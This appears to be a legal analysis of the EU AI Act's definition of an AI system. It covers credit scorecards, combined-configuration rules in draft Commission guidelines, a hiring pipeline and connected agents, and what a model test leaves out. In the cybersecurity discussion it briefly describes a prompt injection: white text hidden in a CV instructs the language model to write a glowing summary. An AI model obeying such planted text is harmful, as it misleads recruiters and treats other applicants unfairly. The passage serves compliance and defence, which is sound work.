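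| 4 | The features as well as the rules | A neural network that reads whole CVs | Yes |

Poretschkin made the judgements in the last column. If paragraph 42 excludes regression, Level 1 falls outside the Act and Level 2 is borderline. If fitting numbers to data already counts as inference, the line between AI and ordinary software moves down to Level 1.

Poretschkin tested the scale by building two credit scorecards from the same public data on 150,000 borrowers. A scorecard gives points for each fact about a borrower, and the total indicates how likely the borrower is to repay. Both scorecards used logistic regression and left out age and number of dependents for ethical reasons.

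An algorithm built most of one scorecard. It used decision trees to divide each variable into bands, such as ranges of monthly income, with boundaries that best separated people who repaid from people who defaulted. It then added variables one at a time, keeping each only if it improved the predictions by a set amount. For the other scorecard, the researchers studied tables of default rates, drew the bands by hand and chose the variables themselves. They used an algorithm only to calculate the final weights. Poretschkin places the automated scorecard at Level 3 and the manual one at Level 1.

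The two scorecards performed almost equally well. Both reached about 0.85 on a standard measure of how well a score separates defaulters from other customers, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Some of their point values were also nearly the same. Both gave 8 points to a customer with no recent payments between 30 and 59 days late. For one such payment, the automated scorecard subtracted 13 points and the manual one 14. That difference hardly matters, since it takes 20 points to double the odds of repayment. A bank could therefore have duties under the Act for one scorecard and none for the other, even though both would treat most customers much the same.

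The level can also change late in development. If an expert merges two of the algorithm's income bands, the scorecard stays at Level 3. If the expert discards the bands and draws new ones, Poretschkin considers that part of the inference gone. This follows from the definition, but it would let a provider reduce its legal exposure by replacing the algorithm's boundaries with similar ones of its own. An authority would have to find out whether the expert had made a judgement or only rounded the algorithm's numbers.

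### A medical model that resists classification

Villalobos-Quesada applied the definition to SPIDeRR, a real product that is not yet in use. It estimates the probability of several rheumatic diseases from an online questionnaire about symptoms such as joint pain and morning stiffness. Researchers chose the questions for their clinical relevance, and logistic regression set the weight of each answer. The weights are now fixed, and a person could in principle do the final calculation by hand.

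SPIDeRR inferred during development, because it derived its weights from patients' data. In use, it only applies a formula, so its inference is very limited or absent. Villalobos-Quesada could not settle whether this makes it an AI system. The Act regulates products on the market, so one could argue that their behaviour in use should count for more than how their makers built them. But Villalobos-Quesada concedes that this is hard to reconcile with the Commission's view that an element of the definition need only be present in one phase.

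The Commission's focus on the building phase makes SPIDeRR look like an AI system. If a system had to do more than apply a fixed formula when in use, a large frozen neural network wouldn't qualify either, because it also applies a fixed formula, though a much longer one. The remaining argument for leaving SPIDeRR out is that its formula is simple. The Act doesn't mention simplicity as a separate test, although recital 12 contrasts AI with "simpler traditional software systems".

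Uncertainty may lead people to assume that the Act applies. Villalobos-Quesada has seen overly cautious readings in her research group and cites a Dutch non-governmental organisation that advises others to "err on the side of caution".

### How consistently people apply the definition

No published study seems to have measured how often people agree when they classify the same systems under the final definition. The closest evidence comes from *Self-Service or Not?* (Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner, 2026), which gave practitioners at a large industrial company an online questionnaire for working out a system's risk class. In the first phase, researchers watched 11 people apply it to their own AI projects, including a legal-text assistant and software that looks for fights on trains. Participants often struggled to tell whether their project met the definition of an AI system. Of the ten who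 answered a follow-up survey, half felt confident using the questionnaire without help.

Another 67 people then used the tool unobserved. Of these, 21 reported difficulty with particular questions. Schnitzer and colleagues single out the explanations of nine, who had trouble with other EU product laws, not with the definition. The study collected its data before the Commission published its guidelines. Each participant also classified a different system, so the study can't show whether two people would classify the same system the same way. It does suggest that even people who knew their own systems well found the definition hard to apply.

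### No ruling from the Court of Justice

The Court of Justice could settle these questions, but it doesn't appear to have interpreted Article 3(1) of the Act yet. The first case referred to it about the Act, C-806/24, began when the Bulgarian phone company Yettel sued a customer over unpaid bills. According to Inside Global Tech's *CJEU receives questions on the AI Act relating to automated decision making* (2025), the customer argued that the company's automatic billing fell under Article 86, which gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions based on AI.

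The Sofia District Court sent the Court of Justice 17 questions, reproduced in the Official Journal of the European Union's *Case C-806/24, YETTEL BULGARIA* (2025), but did not ask what an AI system is. The references to "Article 3(1)" in the questions are to two consumer-protection directives, not the AI Act. The omission is odd, because software that works out a phone bill from a tariff looks like basic data processing, and in that case the Act would not apply. The Sofia court later sent a second reference in the dispute, which the Court of Justice dismissed as manifestly inadmissible in December 2025, according to the Official Journal of the European Union's *Case C-502/25, YETTEL BULGARIA II* (2026).

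Another case from Sofia bears more directly on the definition. MLex's *Bulgarian questions on 'high-risk AI' reach top EU court* (2026) describes a dispute between two insurers in which a court-appointed expert used software that simulates a road accident from data the expert enters. The Bulgarian court asks whether a program that "generates automated outcomes or uses elements of artificial intelligence" counts as high-risk when an expert relies on it. EU Law Radar's *Case C-245/25, DZI* lists the case as pending. To answer, the Court of Justice might have to say whether automated output is enough to make software AI. But the relevant entry in Annex III requires a judicial authority, so the Court could avoid the issue by holding that an expert is not one. Both Bulgarian cases also rely on Article 86, and Smith (2026), in *First EU AI Act cases in front of the courts*, thinks neither can succeed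 on that basis yet.

### What this means for a pipeline

A cut-off rule sold on its own is not an AI system if a person chose the cut-off. If software had instead chosen the cut-off that best separated good past hires from bad ones, the cut-off would have come from data, and the rule would be at Level 1 on Poretschkin's scale.

In the hiring pipeline, the rule acts on a score from the ranking model. The rule still infers nothing, but the rejection now depends on the model's inference. Poretschkin gives the whole workflow the level of its highest component. Under this approach, adding a hand-written rule to a neural network doesn't take the network's output outside the Act.

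The credit scorecards show why the parts have to be judged together. The decision trees that set the income bands were not an AI system by themselves, because they did not predict anything about customers. The final regression, taken alone, would have looked like Level 1. Anyone classifying the automated scorecard would have had to follow the whole process, from the raw data to the points, to see that it belonged at Level 3.

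Industry bodies accept part of this. Before the Act was adopted, banks and credit bureaus argued in EBF's *Joint Industry Statement on AI Definition* (2024) that regression needed regulating only when combined with machine learning. The German Banking Industry Committee now says that a system should be judged by how it functions as a whole, and that regression can be part of an AI system if other components materially shape the decision. The European Central Bank likewise makes an exception for regression inside more complex AI systems. AFME wants to exclude rules engines from the definition unless their joint output with an AI component materially influences the decision. Even under AFME's test, the cut-off in the hiring pipeline would not be excluded, because it removes applicants based on the model's score.

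A whole pipeline can also fall outside the Act. Suppose the software company replaced the CV parser with a fixed online form, scored applicants using a table its staff had written, kept the cut-off and dropped the summaries. The tool would still decide who gets an interview, and it could be just as unfair. If the table deducted points for career breaks, it would put many mothers at a disadvantage. But Annex III applies only to AI systems, so the provider would not need a conformity assessment.

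Data protection law would still offer applicants some protection. In the SCHUFA case, which EU Law Radar summarises, a German credit agency scored people on how likely they were to repay, and a bank decided whether to lend. The Court of Justice held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly on" it. That test depends on how much weight the score carries, not on whether AI produced it, so it could also cover a hand-written points table. But it does not require anyone to assess the tool before it goes on sale.

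The example pipeline's provider couldn't avoid the Act just by replacing the ranking model with a hand-written table, because the bought-in language model would still clearly infer how to write its summaries. Whether the table would have to meet the Act's requirements depends on whether it and the language model belong to the same AI system.

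## Where one AI system begins and ends

Article 3(1) lists the properties an AI system must have but has no rule for counting systems. Five connected programs could therefore be five systems, one system, or one system with some ordinary software attached. The definition also doesn't settle whether a hand-written scoring table belongs to the same AI system as the language model used alongside it. The Act's recitals help distinguish a system from the model inside it, and the Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk systems contain a rule for when several parts count as one system.

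### A model needs other components to become a system

Under recital 97 of the Act, AI models are essential components of AI systems but "do not constitute AI systems on their own". A model becomes a system when someone adds further components, such as a user interface. The ranking model in the hiring pipeline, for example, is not an AI system by itself. It is a file of numbers on a server, and it can't receive a CV or show anyone a score until a developer connects it to software that does those things.

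Article 3 defines general-purpose AI models but not AI models in general. Under Article 3(63), a general-purpose AI model displays significant generality, can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be integrated into a variety of downstream systems or applications. The definition applies however the provider releases the model, but it excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before release. Article 3(66) defines a general-purpose AI system as an AI system that is based on such a model and can serve a variety of purposes, whether people use it directly or integrate it into other AI systems.

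In the hiring example, the terms apply as follows:

| Item | Status under the Act |
|---|---|
| The ranking model alone | AI model, but not a general-purpose one |
| The bought-in language model | General-purpose AI model |
| A public chatbot that runs on the same language model | General-purpose AI system |
| The hiring tool that employers buy | AI system with a specific, high-risk purpose |

The hiring tool contains a general-purpose model but is not a general-purpose system, because employers can use it only for hiring.

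A very small addition can turn a model into an AI system. According to Recital 97, one way to place a model on the market is through an application programming interface (API), which lets other software send requests to the model. A company that sells API access to its language model is therefore supplying a model. If it adds a chat window to the same model, it also supplies an AI system, and its Chapter V duties for the model continue.

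The Commission has said little about the difference between AI systems and general-purpose AI models. Its guidelines on the definition of an AI system leave that distinction out of their scope (paragraph 64). Its July 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models mainly help to distinguish those models from other models. As a rough criterion, a model is general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate text, speech, images or video. A model that only transcribes speech doesn't qualify, even if its training exceeded that threshold. Recital 97 establishes that a system includes more than its model, but neither the recital nor this guidance settles how many of the components around a model belong to the system.

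### General-purpose systems and open-ended purposes

High-risk status under Annex III depends on intended purpose, which makes a general-purpose AI system hard to classify, because the same chatbot can write a recipe or rank CVs. Under paragraph 12 of the European Commission's draft, if a provider presents its system as broadly applicable and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the intended purpose includes those uses and the system is high-risk. This applies particularly where such uses are feasible and reasonably foreseeable. Excluding a use in the terms of service is not enough if the provider's examples or marketing promote it.

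The Business Software Alliance, a trade body, argues that paragraphs 11, 12 and 90 together "effectively eliminate" the general-purpose AI system as a category. AFME says paragraph 12 classifies systems by capability, and wants a high-risk purpose presumed only where there is positive evidence that the provider promotes or facilitates a high-risk use.

The wording of Article 3(12) gives them some support. It defines intended purpose by what the provider specifies, and a provider that never mentions hiring hasn't specified it. But a provider that advertises its system for every kind of office work has arguably specified hiring too.

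### The exemption for systems with a minor role

The Article 6(3) exemption is for systems that don't materially influence decisions. Any one of its four grounds is enough, and the European Commission requires no separate assessment of how risky the system is (paragraph 88). But it interprets each ground narrowly:

- **Narrow procedural tasks** include turning documents into structured data and finding duplicates. Scoring, ranking or labelling material as "useful" is likely to go too far (paragraph 93).
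- **Improving finished human work** can mean flagging errors in it, but not producing a materially different result (paragraph 96).
- **Detecting decision patterns** means comparing completed decisions with earlier ones. The system may not derive criteria from old decisions and propose a new assessment (paragraph 101).
- **Preparatory tasks** supply general information. A recommendation or evaluation in a specific case is not preparatory (paragraph 108).

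Small changes in what a tool does can remove the exemption. In one European Commission example, an AI system is exempt if it writes a job description from tasks and qualifications that a recruiter has chosen. It is high-risk if it chooses the qualifications itself, or if it also judges CVs against the description and recommends candidates.

Profiling rules out the exemption even if the system profiles someone other than an applicant. A system that looks for inconsistencies in hiring decisions could qualify under the third ground, but not if it also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics (paragraph 112).

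The provider's written assessment must describe the system's intended purpose, explain why the use falls under Annex III, identify the ground for exemption and explain why the system does no profiling (paragraph 115). Market surveillance authorities can ask for the assessment, overrule the classification, and fine a provider that misclassified a system to avoid the high-risk duties. The exemption could be narrower than many providers expect, according to Osborne Clarke's *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026).

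### The rule for combined configurations

The European Commission published its draft on 19 May 2026 in three parts, covering general principles, Annex I and Annex III. The rule on combined systems is in the Annex III part, so it doesn't directly concern AI in medical devices and other Annex I products.

The rule may still change, because the European Commission doesn't appear to have adopted the final guidelines by early December. The consultation ran until 23 July, according to the Commission's *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, a help page for companies, and the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded gave the end of 2026 as the scheduled date for the final version. The Commission plans to consult the AI Board, made up of member states' representatives, before adoption, but Uuk's (2026) summary of the Board's 18 November meeting in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* doesn't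 mention the guidelines. Even the final version will not be binding.

In the European Commission's draft, the rule works like this:

1. Several AI systems form part of a more complex AI system (paragraph 75).
2. Their combined intended purpose or their joint outputs materially influence an individual decision (paragraph 75).
3. The whole combination then counts as a single AI system for the purpose of high-risk classification (paragraph 75).
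4. If the intended use of the combined components is on the Annex III list, the combined system is high-risk (paragraph 75).
5. Modules that would qualify for the Article 6(3) exemption by themselves lose it if the overall system influences key aspects of the decisions (paragraphs 75 and 90).
6. The rule extends to AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps and choose some of those steps themselves. It covers agents that coordinate through linked actions, as long as those actions together serve an intended high-risk purpose (paragraph 75).

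The Commission says the rule is meant to prevent circumvention. Without it, the software company could sell its parser, ranking model and summaries as separate products under separate contracts, then claim an exemption for every part that doesn't score anyone.

Parts can meet the second step through either a combined intended purpose, which appears in the provider's documents, or joint outputs, which depend on what the parts do. This makes evasion harder, because a provider that describes its parser as a filing tool but sends the extracted fields to a ranking model still meets the joint-outputs test. In the fourth step, under paragraph 70 of the European Commission's draft, intended purpose alone determines whether a system falls under Article 6(2), so an accidental connection between two programs can't create a high-risk system.

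"Material influence" has no numerical threshold. The European Commission, citing recital 53 of the Act, explains that a system lacks such influence if it doesn't affect the substance, and thereby the outcome, of a decision (paragraph 105). For recruitment, the Commission instead says that a system that evaluates candidates is covered if it "appreciably influences" the decision, for example by prioritising some applicants, even if it doesn't directly determine who gets the job (paragraph 254).

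The rule in paragraph 75 begins with "several AI systems", which fits the hiring pipeline badly because neither the cut-off rule nor a model without an interface is an AI system. Later sentences of the paragraph use the broader terms "components" and "modules", which could include both. The wording hardly matters for a provider that sells the pipeline as one tool for choosing applicants, because the product already has a single intended purpose. Paragraph 75 has more effect when someone divides that product up, or assembles one from parts that other companies sell separately.

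Paragraph 90 of the European Commission's draft is less carefully written than paragraph 75. Paragraph 75 classifies the combined system as high-risk, whereas under paragraph 90 the individual AI system "will still be classified as high-risk" if it forms part of such a combination. This could mean that the component's own provider has a high-risk product. Paragraph 90 also covers any AI system that is part of "complex interconnected systems, such as agentic AI systems", without repeating the condition that the connected parts serve a high-risk purpose. It cites paragraph 72, which is about the meaning of "natural persons", but the Commission probably meant paragraph 75, in which case the condition would apply.

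### Which parts can stay outside

Under paragraph 76 of the European Commission's draft, a function linked to a high-risk system can remain eligible for the Article 6(3) exemption if it is strictly procedural or preparatory, is genuinely separable, and does not "structure or feed" outputs that materially influence the examination of an individual case. Its provider must still document and register it. The same paragraph places a component outside the high-risk rules entirely if it is genuinely separable, is put into service independently, and does not contribute to a high-risk purpose.

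The Commission doesn't explain "genuinely separable". It could mean that the hiring tool would run without the component, that customers can buy the component elsewhere, or that the two programs share no code. A CV parser can meet all these descriptions and still feed the ranking model. The words "structure or feed" may therefore exclude more components than "genuinely separable" does, because most preparatory software exists to structure or feed something.

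### How law firms read the rule

Law firms broadly agree that a provider can't escape the high-risk class by splitting its product. Arthur Cox stays close to the Commission's wording. Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #32* (2026) is slightly stricter on the exception. It merges the two halves of paragraph 76, so a component must be separable, be strictly procedural or preparatory, and not contribute to the high-risk purpose. A provider that follows Freshfields might give up an exemption the Commission's draft would allow, although few components would meet one version and fail the other.

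Gowling WLG goes further by advising that multi-agent or orchestrated environments "must be assessed end-to-end" and that responsibility "sits across the full system". The first phrase is accurate for classification, which is the context in which the firm uses it. But a reader could take it as an instruction to test the whole system, which paragraph 75 does not require. For the hiring pipeline, such a test would feed in realistic CVs and check which applicants reached the recruiter's screen. Paragraph 75 also does not allocate responsibility between companies.

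The European Commission's draft covers only whether an AI system is high-risk, and the Commission plans separate guidelines on the requirements and obligations that follow (paragraph 4). Slaughter and May's *A Look at the Annex 1 and 3 EU AI Act Guidelines* also warns that the draft does not help with the difficult questions of compliance. A provider can therefore use paragraph 75 to work out whether its combination is high-risk, but needs other guidance on how to examine it.

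Wesley Horion, a lawyer at Pinsent Masons, also departs from the draft. In the firm's *Guidelines support providers with ‘high-risk’ AI self-assessments*, he says that classification must reflect the combined impact of the system "as deployed". Under the draft, the provider classifies the system by its intended use before it goes on sale, even if nobody is using it yet (paragraph 78). If a customer connects products in a way that their providers didn't plan, the providers might have to reconsider their classification after every such change under Horion's wording, whereas under the Commission's they would start from what they intended.

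### Objections from the consultation

When the consultation closed, Borak (2026) reported in *Draft EU guidelines could classify more AI systems as high-risk, industry warns* that business groups feared the draft could bring too many systems into the high-risk class. The Centre for Democracy and Technology Europe, a civil society group, also wanted changes. It warned that several of the draft's examples could lead to inconsistent application, according to CADE's *CDT Europe calls for revisions to the European Commission’s draft guidance*.

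AFME makes the most detailed case against the combined-configuration rule. It argues that neither the Act nor the guidelines on the definition provide a legal basis for such a broad idea of an AI system. It fears that a bank that buys the three parts of a workflow from three suppliers, and uses each as its supplier intended, would become the provider of the whole workflow. AFME wants the Commission to confine its interpretation to high-risk systems.

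The final Act left out Parliament's 2023 recital on larger systems that depend on an AI component, which gives this argument some support. But legislators drop recitals for many reasons, and Article 3(1) doesn't limit an AI system to a single program or supplier. The Commission has already accepted part of AFME's request, because paragraph 75 applies only "for the purpose of high-risk classification".

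AFME's other proposals would make the high-risk system smaller. In some cases where complete technical separation isn't feasible, it wants "functional separability" to be enough to exclude a component. Someone would have to be able to identify, document, audit and govern the component independently, and its outputs couldn't directly determine the high-risk outcome. The high-risk requirements would apply only to "the relevant high-risk AI subsystem" and the interfaces necessary for compliance.

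The word "directly" would change a lot, because a parser never directly determines who gets an interview but can indirectly determine the outcome by losing half of an applicant's work history. But AFME is right that a technical connection alone is a poor reason to include a component. For example, an employer's payroll program might receive the names of new staff from the hiring tool without influencing who is hired.

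### The hiring pipeline as one system

The table applies the rule to each part of the pipeline. It also includes an interview scheduler, which the software company might add at the end.

| Part | If someone sold it alone | In the pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| CV parser | Exempt if it only organises CVs for searching | Included, because its fields feed the scores |
| Ranking model with an interface | High-risk | Included |
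| Cut-off rule | Not an AI system | Included on the better reading, because it turns scores into rejections |
| Language model | General-purpose AI model | Included as the component that writes the summaries |
| Recruiter's screen | Ordinary software | Included as the user interface |
| Interview scheduler | Exempt | Can stay exempt |

The scheduler stays exempt because it runs after the recruiter has chosen whom to invite and doesn't influence that choice. It could lose the exemption if the company let it offer the earliest interviews to the highest-scoring applicants and the employer stopped interviewing once it had found someone suitable.

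The classification of the summaries is less certain than the table suggests. The European Commission accepts that software that only presents facts, such as an unaltered employment history, may fall outside the recruitment category (paragraph 254). But a summary alters the CV, because the language model selects which jobs and qualifications to mention, and the recruiter may never open the full version. That selection can change who gets an interview even if every sentence in the summary is true.

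The AI system ends at the screen and does not include the recruiter, because the Act defines an AI system as machine-based. But human oversight is one of the requirements for high-risk systems, so the provider must still consider the recruiter's role.

The version with the hand-written scoring table is harder to classify. Its provider still sells one tool for evaluating applicants, and a recruiter sees the table's scores next to the AI-written summaries. These are joint outputs, so the table is probably part of the high-risk system. But the table rejects some applicants before the AI writes any summary of them, so AI has no effect on those rejections. The provider could argue that the table and cut-off form a separate, earlier system without AI. The best reply is that the provider classifies a product by its intended purpose, not applicant by applicant. Even so, the draft gives no example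 of a combination in which ordinary software rejects applicants and AI only comments on those who remain.

### A translation tool that feeds the pipeline

Suppose an employer in Dublin receives many CVs in French, and the software company adds a translation tool before the parser. As a separate product for translating any kind of document, the tool isn't on the Annex III list, so it doesn't need the Article 6(3) exemption. The tool would need the exemption only if its provider intended it for use in hiring.

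Inside the pipeline, the exception in paragraph 76 doesn't cover the translation tool, even though the company could easily replace it. The translation feeds a score that materially influences an individual decision. For example, if the tool leaves the French word "stage" (internship) untranslated, the parser may not recognise six months of work experience, and the ranking model will score the applicant on a shorter career.

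AFME says paragraph 90 would wrongly include tools such as translation and optical character recognition, which turns scanned documents into text. It asks the Commission to delete the paragraph or to consider whether the specific component makes "a direct and material contribution to the decision". AFME reads the text correctly, but including translation seems justified in this example. Translation errors mainly affect applicants who write in French, and a provider that didn't count translation as part of its system could miss why those applicants scored lower.

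AFME's objection is stronger from the translation company's point of view. Read literally, paragraph 90 could make the translation tool itself high-risk because one customer built it into hiring software, which would be strange for a product that other customers use for menus and manuals. Paragraph 75 supports a narrower reading, in which the hiring tool, including its copy of the translator, is high-risk and the general product keeps its own classification. The Commission could remove the doubt by using paragraph 75's wording in both paragraphs.

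The boundary also depends on who adds the translator. If a recruiter pastes a CV into a website and uploads the English version, the hiring tool's provider has not configured the website as a component. But if the provider's instructions tell employers to translate every CV with a named tool first, that step becomes one of the conditions of use, which Article 3(12) includes in the intended purpose. The named tool is then arguably part of the combined system, even though it runs on another company's servers.

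The same translator could also translate invitation letters into French at the other end of the pipeline. It would then resemble one of the European Commission's examples of an exempt system, which sends applicants personalised emails acknowledging their applications. A mistake in a letter could cause trouble, but the translator would not influence who received a letter.

### Two agents that a customer connects

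An employer buys two AI agents from different companies. One collects applicants' certificates and references and puts them in a file. The other is a general office assistant that handles email and calendars. The employer connects them and tells the office agent to read the files and invite the ten most suitable applicants.

By itself, the document agent resembles tools that the European Commission exempts, such as one that checks professional accreditations against official registers and reports only "confirmed" or "not confirmed". The office agent is a general-purpose AI system. If its provider clearly and consistently excludes high-risk uses, hiring isn't part of its intended purpose. If the provider advertises it as suitable for any office task, paragraph 12 may make it high-risk, whatever the employer connects to it.

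Together, the agents select applicants, and their linked actions materially influence individual decisions, so the combination meets most of the test in paragraph 75. The requirement of an "intended high-risk purpose" is harder to meet, because Article 3(12) defines intended purpose as the provider's intention, and only the employer intended the agents to select anyone. According to the European Commission, a customer who changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk may take on a provider's duties under Article 25, on which the Commission is preparing separate guidelines (paragraph 14). The combination can therefore be a high-risk AI system even though neither agent was one when the employer bought it.

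Read literally, paragraph 90 would make both agents high-risk as soon as they were part of an interconnected system. The two providers' legal duties would then depend on what a customer did after the sale, which the providers might never find out. That is hard to reconcile with paragraph 78, under which a provider assesses the intended use before placing the system on the market.

If the recruiter reads the files and picks the ten applicants, and the office agent only books their interviews, the agents are still connected, but the office agent no longer influences the choice. In a similar banking example from AFME, an agent retrieves documents for a loan application, extracts facts, identifies missing items, consults the bank's policies and drafts a non-binding memo for a human reviewer. It doesn't score the applicant or recommend a decision, and a separate model assesses creditworthiness.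 AFME wants the Commission to confirm that such an agent is not high-risk.

Most of those tasks look preparatory, but the memo does not qualify under the current draft. Information counts as preparatory only if it is a general input, such as a reference to the relevant law, and a memo about one applicant is specific to the case. AFME asks the Commission to allow case-specific information as long as the agent doesn't evaluate, rank or recommend. That test would work for a list of missing documents but would be harder to apply to a memo, because its emphasis can favour an applicant even if it recommends nothing.

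AFME also suggests that records of an agent's tool calls, limits on its permissions, and points where a human must approve an action should count as evidence of separability. The permission limits seem the most useful. If the office agent has no access to applicants' files, it can't rank the applicants, whereas a log only shows afterwards that it did.

Agents also raise a problem because, unlike fixed pipelines, they can call different tools for different tasks. The office agent might only book interviews on Monday, then read the files and rank the applicants on Tuesday because a request was worded differently. Paragraph 75 has no rule for a combination that changes during use.

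## Does the definition require auditing whole systems?

Knowing which components belong to the hiring tool doesn't tell its provider how much of the tool to examine. The argument that the provider must examine all of it has four premises:

1. The Act's high-risk duties apply to AI systems.
2. An AI system is more than its model.
3. Components that jointly shape a decision form one system.
4. Testing the model alone cannot show that a system meets those duties.

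If all four hold, the evidence that a high-risk AI system complies has to cover the whole system.

Article 3(1) doesn't mention audits, tests or evidence. A spam filter meets the definition just as a hiring tool does, but nobody has to audit it. The definition only determines what the Act's duties apply to, so any obligation to examine a whole system must come from those duties.

### The duties apply to systems

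Under Article 8, high-risk AI systems must comply with the requirements in Articles 9 to 15. Almost all of these requirements apply to the system as a whole. For example, it must record events, allow human oversight and be accurate enough for its purpose. None of these articles requires a model to comply with anything. Recital 37 of the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the July amendment, lists "unpredictable model behaviour" as one of several risks inherent to AI systems, along with bias, poor robustness, attacks by third parties and lack of transparency.

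This focus on systems is older than the current definition, since the Commission's 2021 proposal already regulated AI systems. Mökander, Axente and colleagues (2021), in *Conformity Assessments and Post-market Monitoring*, read the proposal as a plan for a Europe-wide ecosystem of AI auditing. It used the word "audit" only a few times, mostly in its annexes, but they counted the conformity assessment before sale and the provider's monitoring afterwards as auditing. Both are in the final Act. The think tank CERRE (2025) also describes a framework that lawmakers originally built around AI systems and their providers. The final wording of Article 3(1) therefore did not move the law from models to systems.

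Auditing practice would have to change to cover whole systems. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) cites a count by Rismani and colleagues in which about 57% of measures for responsible AI targeted the model and only 3% the full system. A provider that picks from the usual tools will mostly produce evidence about its model, while the Act requires evidence about the whole system.

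### If the rule on combined components changes

Recital 97 states that a model is not an AI system on its own, which settles the second premise. The premise about components that jointly shape a decision has weaker support because it comes from draft guidelines on classification, which the Commission could still narrow.

For most products, the argument would still hold in that case. The hiring tool has one provider and one intended purpose, whatever happens to the draft. Several duties also cover how a system interacts with things outside it. Annex IV requires the provider to describe how the system interacts with hardware or software that is not part of it, including other AI systems. Article 15 covers faults caused by interaction with other systems, and monitoring under Article 72 includes, where relevant, analysing the system's interactions with other AI systems.

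Even if the provider persuaded an authority that its French translation tool was a separate system, it would still have to document the connection between the two systems and consider how translation errors affect applicants. The draft rule matters more when the parts come from different companies and nobody sells the combination as a product.

### What a test of the ranking model leaves out

Suppose the software company has tested its ranking model well. Staff typed the details of 5,000 old applications into the right fields by hand, and the model's ranking closely matched that of experienced recruiters. When the company changed applicants' names, the scores stayed the same. How much of each duty does this evidence cover?

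Article 9 requires the provider to identify and reduce the known and reasonably foreseeable risks that the system poses to health, safety and fundamental rights, and to repeat this process throughout the system's life. The provider must consider foreseeable misuse as well as the intended use. The model test could reveal some of these risks, such as lower scores for women than for men with the same experience, but not that recruiters treat a two-point difference as decisive or that the cut-off turns a small scoring error into a rejection.

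Article 9 also requires providers to test high-risk AI systems to ensure that they perform consistently for their intended purpose and comply with the requirements for such systems. Providers must do this testing before the system goes on the market, against metrics and thresholds that they set in advance. The software company has tested a component of its system, which probably doesn't count as testing the system.

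Data is the hardest case for the argument, because Article 10 is largely about training models. Under the wording that the European Parliament and Council adopted in July 2026, a provider that uses trained models must develop its system with training, validation and testing data of sufficient quality. The data must be relevant, representative enough and as free of errors as possible, and the provider must check it for biases. A data scientist can check much of this for the ranking model without seeing the rest of the pipeline.

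But Article 10 also applies to high-risk systems that contain no trained model, such as expert systems, so it can't be purely about models. For those systems, its rules cover only the testing data. The data must also suit the setting in which people will use the system. The company tested its model on fields that staff had entered correctly, but in use the model receives whatever the parser extracts. Test data without the parser's mistakes may be a poor sample of the inputs the model receives in use.

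The technical documentation under Article 11 has to demonstrate that the system complies. Annex IV lists what the documentation must contain, and the model test would supply some of it, since the annex asks for metrics, test procedures, and dated and signed test reports. The annex also asks for:

- an account of the architecture that explains how software components build on or feed into each other
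- any third-party tools or pre-trained systems, and how the provider integrated them
- a description of the user interface
- the system's expected accuracy for its intended purpose, both overall and for the specific groups on whom employers will use it

Annex IV requires a provider to describe how the parts of a system connect, not just the model. Here, the provider has to write down that the parser's fields go to the ranking model, that the score goes to the cut-off rule, and that only applicants who pass the cut-off get a summary. This is good evidence that the legislators had whole systems in mind, but weaker evidence that whole systems must be tested, because an engineer could describe the architecture from design documents without running the tool.

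Testing a model does not show what the whole system logs. Under Article 12, the system must automatically record events over its lifetime so that people can trace situations where it may present a risk. If a rejected applicant complains, a record of the score explains little, and an investigator would also want to know what the parser extracted and which cut-off applied that week. The Act prescribes minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, so a hiring tool's provider has some freedom in what it records.

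Article 14 requires the system to be designed, including its interface tools, so that people can oversee it effectively. They must be able to understand its limits, notice when something is wrong, override it, stop it, and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. The company's test involved no recruiters. To learn whether oversight works, the company could have recruiters use the system with some wrong scores planted in it and count how many they catch. Even if they caught them all, the cut-off would remain a problem, because recruiters can't override a rejection they never see.

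A system can also work too fast for people to oversee. *Governance-as-Code* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) describes an advisory agent that retrieves information, scores a risk and makes a recommendation in under two seconds, faster than any reviewer can follow. A tester who measured only the accuracy of the agent's scores would not notice this problem.

The model test is most useful for Article 15, on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, but even there it covers only part of the requirements. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025) defines accuracy as the capability of the AI system to perform the task for which it was designed. It warns against confusing this with statistical accuracy, which is only one possible metric. For the hiring tool, agreement with past recruiters is at best an indirect measure of this capability. Article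 13 requires the provider to state the system's accuracy in the instructions for use, so an employer who reads a figure for the model alone could easily expect too much of the tool.

Under the robustness rule, the system must be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, particularly those that arise from interaction with people or other systems. For the hiring tool, these might include a two-column CV that the parser reads straight across, or a recruiter who enters the vacancy's requirements in the wrong field. The cybersecurity rule lists some attacks on models, such as tampering with the training data, which auditors can look for by testing the model. But an applicant could also hide white text in a CV that instructs the language model to write a glowing summary, and that attack would enter through the parser without involving the ranking model.

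Article 17 requires the provider to have written procedures, including for design, testing, data management and incident reporting, and to set out who is responsible for what. The model test shows, at most, that staff followed one of these procedures once.

Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse data on the system's performance after the sale, for as long as the system is in use, and to check that it still complies, which no test before sale can do. The Commission must publish guidance on the monitoring plan, with a voluntary template, by 2 September 2027, three months before the duties for hiring tools start.

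Paul and Nandy give an example of what monitoring should catch. A chatbot that advises on creditworthiness looks up documents before it answers. Three weeks after the conformity assessment, its team rebuilds the document index, and the share of answers with invented content rises from 4% to 9%. The figures are made up, but the mechanism is realistic. Because the model's weights have not changed, repeating the old model test would not reveal the problem.

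Paul and Nandy add that no reassessment is required, because a change that leaves the weights alone is not a "substantial modification". That conclusion seems unjustified, because the Act's definition of the term doesn't mention weights. An unplanned change that affects compliance is enough, and doubling the error rate could well affect compliance. In practice, though, the provider finds out about the higher error rate only if it keeps measuring the whole chatbot's answers.

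### Evidence about the whole does not have to be one test

The fourth premise therefore holds, but more strongly for some requirements than for others. A model test helps a lot in checking accuracy and data, but hardly at all in checking logging, oversight or monitoring.

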